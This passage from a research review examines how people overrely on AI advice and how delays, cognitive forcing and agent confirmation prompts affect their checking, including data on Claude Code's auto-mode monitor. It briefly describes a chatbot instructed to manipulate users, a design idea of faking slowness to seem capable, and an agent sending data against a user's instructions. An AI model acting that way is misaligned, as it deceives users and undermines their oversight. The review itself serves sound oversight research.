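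| AI, always 17.5 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving people more time when the AI's confidence was low made almost no difference by itself. Adding the confidence label helped them reject wrong predictions made with low confidence, but overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Nobody saw the label without the adjusted times, so the label alone might have worked as well. Even the best AI group did far worse on the students behind these wrong predictions than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI, so the extra time fell far short of undoing the harm of seeing a wrong prediction.

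People who got the adjusted times without the label also agreed with the AI less often when it was confident (84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the other two groups without the label). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses on doubtful cases made the AI look worse than it was. If so, people took a delay meant to give them time to think as a sign that the AI was less reliable.

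These experiments used simple tasks and, in Rastogi and colleagues' case, a basic statistical model. Their results may not carry over to chatbots, where people seem to make little use of a wait. Only 5 of the 140 people who noticed a delay in Tan and colleagues' study described using it productively, for example by rereading the instructions or planning their next question. All five had waited 9 seconds. People judging an image can keep looking at it while the algorithm works, but a chatbot user who has asked for a draft reply has little to examine until it appears.

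A chatbot user can also take as long as she likes to think after the answer arrives. The advantage of a pause beforehand is that she can form a view before the AI's answer influences her, but an empty pause gives her no particular reason to do so. Tan and colleagues suggest using the pause to ask her a question, such as what she expects the answer to include. Other researchers have since run experiments comparing plain waiting with stronger steps like this.

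Too little time does harm, as the 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment showed. But spending longer on advice doesn't always help. Haduong and Smith found that people judging hotel reviews spent more time considering the AI's advice when more money was at stake, yet their overall accuracy stayed close to chance.

Researchers could separate the two effects of delay by changing only what they tell people about it. For example, they could make all participants wait 10 seconds for an answer, but tell half of them that the wait was due to a queue at the server. That half would have no reason to take the wait as a sign of effort, but would have as much time to think as the others.

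### What "Thought for 40 seconds" means

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long stretch of text before they answer, and many chatbots show how long this took. This time can reflect real computation, unlike an artificial delay. Whether a longer time means a better answer depends on what is being compared.

A model will often give a better answer to the same hard problem if it is allowed to reason for longer, which is why companies offer "thinking" modes alongside fast ones. But models also tend to reason for longer when a question is harder, and they make more mistakes on hard questions.

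Suppose a model spends 5 seconds on easy questions and gets 95% right. It spends 60 seconds on hard ones and gets 70% right, compared with the 50% it would get in 5 seconds. The extra reasoning makes its answers to hard questions more accurate, but the 60-second answers are still wrong six times as often as the 5-second ones. A user who trusts slower answers more will therefore be less careful about checking the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

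Response time also depends on factors unrelated to reasoning. Chen and colleagues observed that answers of the same length from the same model took different times to arrive because of the load on the provider's servers. Thinking time is therefore most informative to users who know how long that model normally takes on similar questions, and few people keep track of this.

There is little direct evidence on how people interpret these displays, and none of the experiments described here compared displayed thinking time with the accuracy of the answers. The existing evidence suggests that many people would see a long thinking time as a good sign. Tan and colleagues' participants often did so without any display. Efendić and colleagues' results with hard forecasts suggest that the tendency may be strongest on difficult questions, where it would do the most harm.

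The words in the display can also raise trust without good reason. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues had people discuss a bad habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. In two of the three groups, a "thinking" message appeared for 5 seconds before each answer. One version said that the chatbot aimed to give expert guidance based on psychological studies. People who saw it described the chatbot as trustworthy and competent, while those who saw no message described theirs as making little effort. But the researchers used the same instructions to generate the final advice in every group, so the message didn't reflect any extra expertise.

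A company could exploit this. Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Users can't see how long the computation really took, so they couldn't detect the added delay. Tan and colleagues argue that companies should tell users when they slow answers down on purpose, or let users control the pace. That would prevent deception, but even an accurate timer could mislead people who think a long time means the answer is probably right.

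## Making people think before they accept an answer

Designers can add a step that is hard to complete without thinking, such as having users enter their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing. They often count a plain wait as cognitive forcing too, although it gives people time to think without giving them anything specific to think about.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation. A pilot who has landed thousands of times still runs through a checklist, because familiar tasks are the easiest to do without paying attention. In medicine, many wrong diagnoses come from bias or from putting the facts together badly, not from a lack of knowledge. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, describe two remedies. Medical schools can teach doctors about these errors in advance, or hospitals can add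 a step during the decision, such as a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite research suggesting that adding a step improves diagnoses more than teaching does.

A checklist has an advantage over most of the steps that designers have tried with AI because it names particular things that might be wrong. A pilot who reads "landing gear" looks at the landing gear. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds or type a reply to a warning must often work out what to look for.

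### The main designs

Suppose a doctor is using a program that suggests diagnoses for a patient with chest pain. She might have to enter her own diagnosis before seeing the program's, and then decide whether to change hers. The program can't influence her first answer, and if the two diagnoses conflict, she knows that at least one is wrong.

The suggestion could also stay hidden until she clicks a button to see it. She would probably look at the case before clicking. Buçinca and colleagues also cite evidence that people may resist advice they didn't ask for when it contradicts their first idea. But she might click straight away, which would make the button pointless, or never click and get no help.

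Designers may delay an AI's suggestion in the hope that users will form their own theory while they wait, then test the suggestion against it. Users may instead check their messages, or take the delay as a sign that the AI put effort into its answer.

Another approach shows the user the suggestion immediately, but she must explain why it might be wrong, or state the assumptions behind it, before she can accept it. The suggestion has already influenced her by then, but she has something specific to examine.

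The program could also hide its diagnosis and show only part of its work, such as the test results that counted most in its calculation, so that she can't copy its answer.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that existing forcing designs still explain only the option that the AI recommends. A doctor who doubts that option gets little help in thinking of a better one.

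### An experiment with meals

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They showed 199 American online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for carbohydrates and flavor. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient other than the one with the most carbohydrates.

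Each participant used two versions of the interface. In the ordinary AI versions, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. In the forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another version had no AI.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
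|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got the whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The last column combines the three forcing versions. They didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which works best.

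Forcing clearly made people less likely to choose the AI's wrong ingredient, and raised their score from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong. People also seem to have become better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, because their score on all meals stayed at 57%. If they had only been ignoring the AI at random, they would have had to ignore it about 46% of the time to get the same improvement, and their score on all meals would have fallen to about 50%.

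They also rejected more correct suggestions, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note. For every hundred meals, people under forcing got about five more ingredients right where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. The net gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time, so someone who copied every suggestion would have beaten the average participant with forcing by 18 percentage points. People with forcing missed the right ingredient on about a third of the meals where the AI had found it. Underreliance therefore lowered their accuracy more than overreliance did, and forcing slightly increased underreliance.

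Waiting 30 seconds for each of a hundred suggestions takes 50 minutes. If waiting worked about as well as the other forcing versions, it led to roughly one more correct ingredient in that time.

Cognitive forcing made people rate the system only slightly worse. On 5-point scales, they found it more complex (2.95 with forcing, 2.64 without) but no more difficult, and the small drops in trust and in willingness to use it frequently could have been due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off between popularity and effectiveness, because people who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. However, people who trust an AI are probably more likely to follow its mistakes whatever the interface, so the correlation doesn't show that a step has to be unpleasant to work.

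Even mild dislike matters when users can stop using a system. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may put up with extra effort, but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand it.

### Who benefits

Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, research in many fields has found that high scorers seek out more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues used four questions from the measure to split their participants into high and low scorers.

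| | High scorers, explanation | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanation | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Got the whole swap right, AI wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Got the whole swap right, all meals | 44% | 43% | 25% | 21% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

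The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think (the high scorers), and might therefore widen the gap between them and the low scorers. When the AI was wrong, only the high scorers clearly got more whole swaps right. But their gain was only about 6 percentage points larger than the low scorers', with a margin of error of roughly 8, so the difference could be chance. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers.

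Skill at the task may explain part of any difference. When the AI was wrong, low scorers chose a wrong ingredient of their own on almost 40% of the meals, compared with about 15% for high scorers. Making people think first leads them to use their own knowledge, which helps less if that knowledge is poor.

With forcing, high scorers trusted the AI less and were less keen to use it frequently, even though they may have benefited most. Low scorers' ratings didn't clearly change.

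Other research links need for cognition to larger benefits. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites a finding that high scorers gained more from an explanation without a recommendation. *Communications of the ACM* mentions a larger experiment by researchers at Beijing Normal University on people's skepticism about ChatGPT's answers. It found a pattern similar to the one Buçinca and colleagues reported.

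### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues credit the meal experiment with showing that people overrely less when they have to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues reported no version of that experiment that asked people to do this. Ghosh and colleagues' own experiment comes closer, but it used long pieces of writing instead of single suggestions.

Many AI tools now list the steps they will take before carrying them out. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed such plans, along with the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks. In one task, the AI analyzed almost 1,000 words of product reviews, and in another it reorganized the minutes of a city council meeting. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which GPT-4o had produced beforehand. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps), and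 each error carried over into the draft.

After reading the plan and draft, participants rated how ready they were for use. What came next depended on the group:

| Group | Step before the final judgment | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Click "Proceed" | 60 |
| Assumptions | Pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed | 45 |
| What-if | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 |
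| Both | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt | 59 |

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for the planted errors.

They concluded that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance. People who answered it accepted the fewest flawed drafts and wrongly rejected the fewest sound ones, which is consistent with better discrimination. But neither rate differed significantly from that of the group with no prompt. The only significant difference in overreliance was between the assumptions group and the what-if group, which accepted the most flawed drafts. This difference may have arisen because the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance or because the what-if prompt increased it.

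An appendix makes this harder to interpret. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, accuracy is 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group with no prompt. The model reverses the order of all four groups in the raw results. It also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, although people actually did worse on those tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the model is predicting mistakes instead of correct judgments. In that case, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% with no prompt, which would be a large benefit. However, the difference between these groups is clear in one of the paper's tests but not in another, so the benefit remains uncertain.

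The uneven group sizes are another reason for doubt. The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, so the sizes should have been nearly equal, but some people dropped out. If the less patient people left the assumptions group, those who remained would look more careful even if the prompt had no effect. But 59 people finished in the group that answered both prompts, so the assumptions prompt doesn't seem to make people drop out.

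The researchers also counted how often people changed their readiness ratings, as a sign that they were reconsidering their trust in the AI. People changed their ratings more often with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt, but this difference was no longer significant after adjustment. The count includes both increases and decreases in the ratings, so it can't show whether trust fell.

Reported workload was similar in all four groups, but the researchers don't report how long each group took. People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, even though the combination didn't clearly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each prompt and the version without one, six preferred the assumptions prompt, four the what-if prompt and one no prompt. One interviewee found the what-if prompt "more mental work than I expected".

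This experiment gives little support to the idea that forcing people to think works best for those who enjoy thinking. The researchers' model of accuracy didn't improve significantly when they let the effect of the prompts vary with people's traits and experience, including their need for cognition.

### Forced replies to warnings

Requiring more effort from people doesn't necessarily protect them better. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to manipulate people at ten points in the conversations, for example by flattering them or by describing one hotel warmly and the other in a single plain sentence.

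In two of the five groups, when a separate program detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and participants saw a message prompting them to reconsider what the chatbot had written. One group could dismiss the message, while the other had to write a reply, of any length or quality, before continuing.

People without any help chose the option the chatbot favored 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who saw a message they could dismiss. The rate for people who had to write a reply was 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either of the other two. Half of the people without help chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the message.

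Each group had only 30 people, so this result doesn't prove that the written reply made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that it helped. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, although they didn't measure attention. People may also have tired of replying. The program missed some manipulation and raised some false alarms, so on average people in that group had to write about 13 replies in 28 turns of conversation.

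The researchers counted only choices where the chatbot was steering people, so their results can't show whether the dismissible message improved people's judgment or made them less willing to follow the chatbot in general.

### Biased advice in psychiatric emergencies

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and co-authors, in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with biased AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the effect of the bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

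The result suggests that forcing neither helped people spot the biased advice nor made them much warier of the AI in general, since either change should have reduced the bias's influence on them. It isn't a direct test of whether people could tell right advice from wrong, because a measure of bias doesn't separate the two.

The task may be part of the reason. In the meal experiment, people could find the AI's mistake by looking at the photograph. Nobody can check in advance whether a patient will become violent, so someone who thinks harder about a recommendation may still find no definite reason to reject it.

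Changing how the AI presents its advice may work better for this kind of decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between calling for medical help and calling the police in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a description of the case, they kept to their original decisions.

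This apparent success doesn't establish better calibration, because a flag that doesn't change people's decisions would be of little use when the AI is right and they are wrong. Researchers would also need to test cases in which good advice could correct a mistake.

### Showing part of a solution

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and co-authors tested whether people would think more if the AI left out part of its explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

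People relied less on wrong suggestions when given partial explanations than when given none, and least when given full explanations. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, since a partial explanation leaves people more of the checking to do. Reliance on wrong suggestions alone doesn't show whether people got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

Partial help may be more useful for learning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Gajos and Mamykina, who found that people retained knowledge only when they actively considered an AI's recommendations rather than simply accepting them. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Kazemitabaar and co-authors on people learning to program, in which the most effective of the methods tested had learners reason through a program's structure step by step before seeing the AI's code. Having to finish the work can benefit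 students even if they don't catch any more errors.

Partial help is harder to study in open-ended writing. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write two short pieces about an O. Henry story. The AI gave a complete answer for an analytical task, but only key points and a structure for a creative one. People who saw a complete answer wrote text that resembled it more closely in wording and tone. But each task came with only one type of help, so either the task or the help could have caused the difference. The researchers also made sure the AI's suggestions were accurate, so copying them wasn't necessarily a mistake.

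### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own tend to anchor on it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions if they decided alone before seeing the AI's recommendation.

People who have committed to an answer may defend it even when it is wrong. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one only about a third of the time.

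Suppose a psychologist is right 80% of the time alone, behaves like the people in those datasets, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, answering before she sees its advice raises her accuracy to about 85%, short of the 90% she would reach by copying it. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, answering first keeps her accuracy at about 80%, whereas copying would lower it to 70%.

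Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and were more likely to accept them, when these matched their own expert judgment.

Some of this is reasonable, because agreement is evidence that both are right. If the psychologist and the AI are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will be right about 94% of the time when they agree. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so she loses nothing on average by keeping her own answer. But if the AI is right 90% of the time and she is still right 80% of the time, the AI will be right in about 69% of their disagreements. A habit of keeping her own answer would then lead to more mistakes than switching, since advice can improve her decision only when it differs from what she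 already thinks.

Agreement between a psychologist and an AI is weaker evidence that they are right if the AI was trained on other psychologists' past decisions, because it may have learned mistakes that she also tends to make. Having her answer first wouldn't reveal those mistakes, since both answers would be wrong in the same way.

People may also be reluctant to waste the effort they put into their own answer, as Ronayne and Sgroi's results on sunk cost suggested.

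That effort is small when the task is to pick an ingredient from a photograph, but much larger for professional work like the GDPval tasks described earlier, which took experts hours. If people had to produce a complete answer first, the AI couldn't save them any time. For a long report, they could instead write down the main points they expect it to include, then compare the AI's draft with their list.

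## Confirmation prompts for actions taken by AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks as well as write answers. It can run commands, edit files, send email or buy a ticket. A wrong answer from a chatbot does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistake within a second. Many agents therefore ask the user to approve certain actions before taking them.

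When a model proposes an action, such as deleting a folder, the software around it compares the action with a list of permissions. The software runs actions the user has already allowed, blocks those the user has prohibited, and shows a confirmation prompt for the rest. The user can usually allow the action once, deny it, or allow all similar actions from then on.

### What the user sees

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some show only "Allow this action?" Even a programmer can't always judge a command from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

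A confirmation request can look harmless even when the action would violate the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so she can spot the problem only if she knows how the agent made the file.

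Prompts multiply because an agent splits a task into many small actions. Claude Code, a programming agent, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Fixing one bug can take several rounds of editing a file and running the tests. Some people also run three or four agents at once. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

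Users often have little choice about when agents ask for confirmation. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the usual alternative to frequent prompts was automatic approval that users could barely see or control. When they set email to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, Claude still created a draft without asking. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings.

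### Habituation to warnings

People pay less attention to a prompt or warning the more often they see it. Psychologists call this habituation, and with approval prompts it is also called approval fatigue. It can start almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to show that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetition. Warnings whose appearance varied held people's attention better.

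Yet people do heed some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users ignored only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. When the browser couldn't confirm a website's identity, they ignored 33% of warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

One likely reason is that warnings about malicious software and fake sites were almost always right, while a warning about a site's identity often meant only that its owner had set something up badly. The gap between the browsers is harder to explain. Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site, but Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one suspicious site and visited another nine times would therefore have ignored 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome users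 may also have paid less attention because they saw more warnings.

Firefox required three clicks to get past this warning and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks explain the difference in how many people did so. Extra clicks take effort but give people nothing new to consider, and about 85% of those who had made the first two clicks in Firefox went on to make the third. For warnings about malicious software and fake sites, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox but didn't stop more people.

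Browser warnings have improved since then. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed over 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings. They report that better designs had led more people to heed the warnings, though many still didn't understand them.

Doctors face a similar stream of interruptions from software that warns about drug interactions or reminds them of recommended tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

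The researchers tested two explanations. Clinicians might get used to an alert over time (habituation), or they might receive too many to pick out the useful ones (overload). Each additional reminder per visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. These results fit overload better than simple habituation, although six reminders are too few to rule habituation out.

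Ignoring an alert is sometimes the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 drug alerts that clinicians had overridden and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the clinicians who overrode alerts most. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed.

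Ranking alerts by severity may help. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and co-authors in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software ranked alerts, and 34% where it didn't. Given the 100% rate, clinicians may not have been able to refuse those alerts. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, notes that the evidence for this and other remedies comes from single sites.

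An agent's permission prompts have most of the features that lead people to ignore warnings. They are frequent, they look alike, and nearly all of them concern harmless actions.

### What Claude Code's users caught

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user sees few prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives Anthropic's evidence for the change.

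Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. If 99.5% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, so a user who approves 97% is rejecting too many, even though that approval rate sounds careless.

Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

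Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow from those:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using human review and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, which suggests that those 116 commands were also harder for people to recognize.

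If the testers refused ordinary commands as rarely as Claude Code's users do (3% of the time), they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so they weren't clicking entirely at random. That gives a d′, a measure of how well dangerous actions are distinguished from harmless ones, of about 0.8. For auto mode, d′ is about 3.9, using the rate at which an earlier version blocked harmless actions (0.4%). Both figures mix data from different groups, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

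People also did worse later in a session, refusing about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts, compared with about 17% early on. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Habituation is a natural explanation, but part of the decline could be because testers who click through quickly would reach 50 prompts more often. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random.

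Even early in a session, people caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Showing them fewer prompts might keep that rate from falling to 5%, but judging by these figures, it probably wouldn't make them good reviewers.

Suppose a programmer answers 2,000 confirmation prompts and spends five seconds on each, for a total of 2.8 hours. If ten of the commands are dangerous and she catches 13.6% of them, she stops 1.4, or about one for every two hours she spends answering prompts.

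If auto mode is already running, it stops about 8.9 of the ten dangerous commands, and her review of all 2,000 commands stops only another 0.06 on average. To stop one more, she would have to spend 49 hours answering about 35,000 prompts. At $40 an hour, her review is worth doing only if a dangerous command costs more than about $2,000. Deleting a company's customer records could easily cost more than that, so even a poor reviewer can be worth having where the possible damage is large. But if only one command in 2,000 is dangerous, the threshold rises to about $20,000.

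More prompts can lead a reviewer to catch fewer dangerous commands, because each prompt may use up attention that later ones need. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer, not data from real people. Anthropic's figures show how it could happen. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that will catch about 8% over a session of 200 prompts. If the software asked her about only 50 commands, and those included four-fifths of the dangerous ones, she would catch nearly 14% of all the dangerous commands.

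### Reasons for caution about the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and people get more use out of an agent that interrupts them less. The company also designed the experiment, chose what counted as dangerous, and built the automated check that performed better. The gap is large enough that bias is unlikely to explain all of it, but another group should repeat the experiment.

The testers also weren't working on their own code. Someone whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a command and knows which folders matter. The testers knew they were in a test environment, so some may have recognized the danger and approved the command anyway because it couldn't do any real damage. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, some because they felt safe there.

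Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode. If they tend to approve commands by hand when working on important systems, where mistakes do more damage, manual approval would look worse than it is.

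Some engineers switch from auto mode to manual approval for certain tasks. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer who checks each action himself when the agent is changing live infrastructure. Another goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

### Why people do better in other experiments

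People have refused far more bad actions in other studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action refused 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

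In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action refused 45% of the unsafe ones.

Both studies used short sessions in which about half the prompts should have been refused, and participants knew that their only task was to judge them. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers were doing coding work, and a single dangerous command appeared among perhaps dozens of ordinary ones. That setup is much closer to how people use agents, and the low catch rate is consistent with the research on inspectors and rare targets mentioned earlier.

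Hossain and colleagues also tested whether better information helps. Their four groups saw progressively more:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Typical time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
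| The same facts, with the action's effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

With the last version in the invoice example, the user would see that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. She would not be told that this broke her instructions, so she would still have to judge for herself.

People who saw more became warier in general, approving fewer safe actions as well as fewer unsafe ones, but they also got better at telling the two apart. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Each group had only 20 people, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

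When danger is rare, fuller prompts take a lot of time and lead people to refuse many safe commands. Suppose they had the same effect on the programmer with 2,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous. Compared with short descriptions, the fullest version would stop about three more dangerous commands, but she would also refuse about 116 more safe ones and spend an extra 9.4 hours reading. She would probably stop reading long before the end, which would reduce the benefit.

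### Approving a plan or approving each step

Some agents present a plan for the user to approve before they start. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

People may well review plans more carefully than commands, since a plan comes once per task and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. But plans and commands differ in other ways that affect how often people reject them. People may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, and they lose little by doing so before the agent has done any work. A command usually follows from a task or plan they have already accepted, so they have less to object to. Anthropic planted no errors in the plans, so the 39% doesn't show how many bad plans people catch. In Ghosh and colleagues' writing experiment,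 which did plant errors, people often accepted flawed plans and the drafts based on them.

Approving a plan also can't replace all later checks, because an agent may depart from the plan or run into something it doesn't cover. For example, a person might approve "Clean up the project folder" without knowing which files the agent will treat as clutter. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and co-authors in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's progress at points during the task to confirming everything at the end. Confirming at a few points could limit the number of prompts while still giving people a chance to catch departures from the plan, but the participants' preference doesn't show whether people would catch more mistakes this way.

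### Switching the prompts off

Confirmation prompts don't protect users who have turned them off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written at least one rule that let it run commands without asking. Some of these rules allow any command. Many others allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. The report also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off.

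In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of the programmers who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the programmers are probably less careful than they suggest. Still, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to change or delete things or to gain extra privileges. They seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, which works only if the prompt shows the risk.

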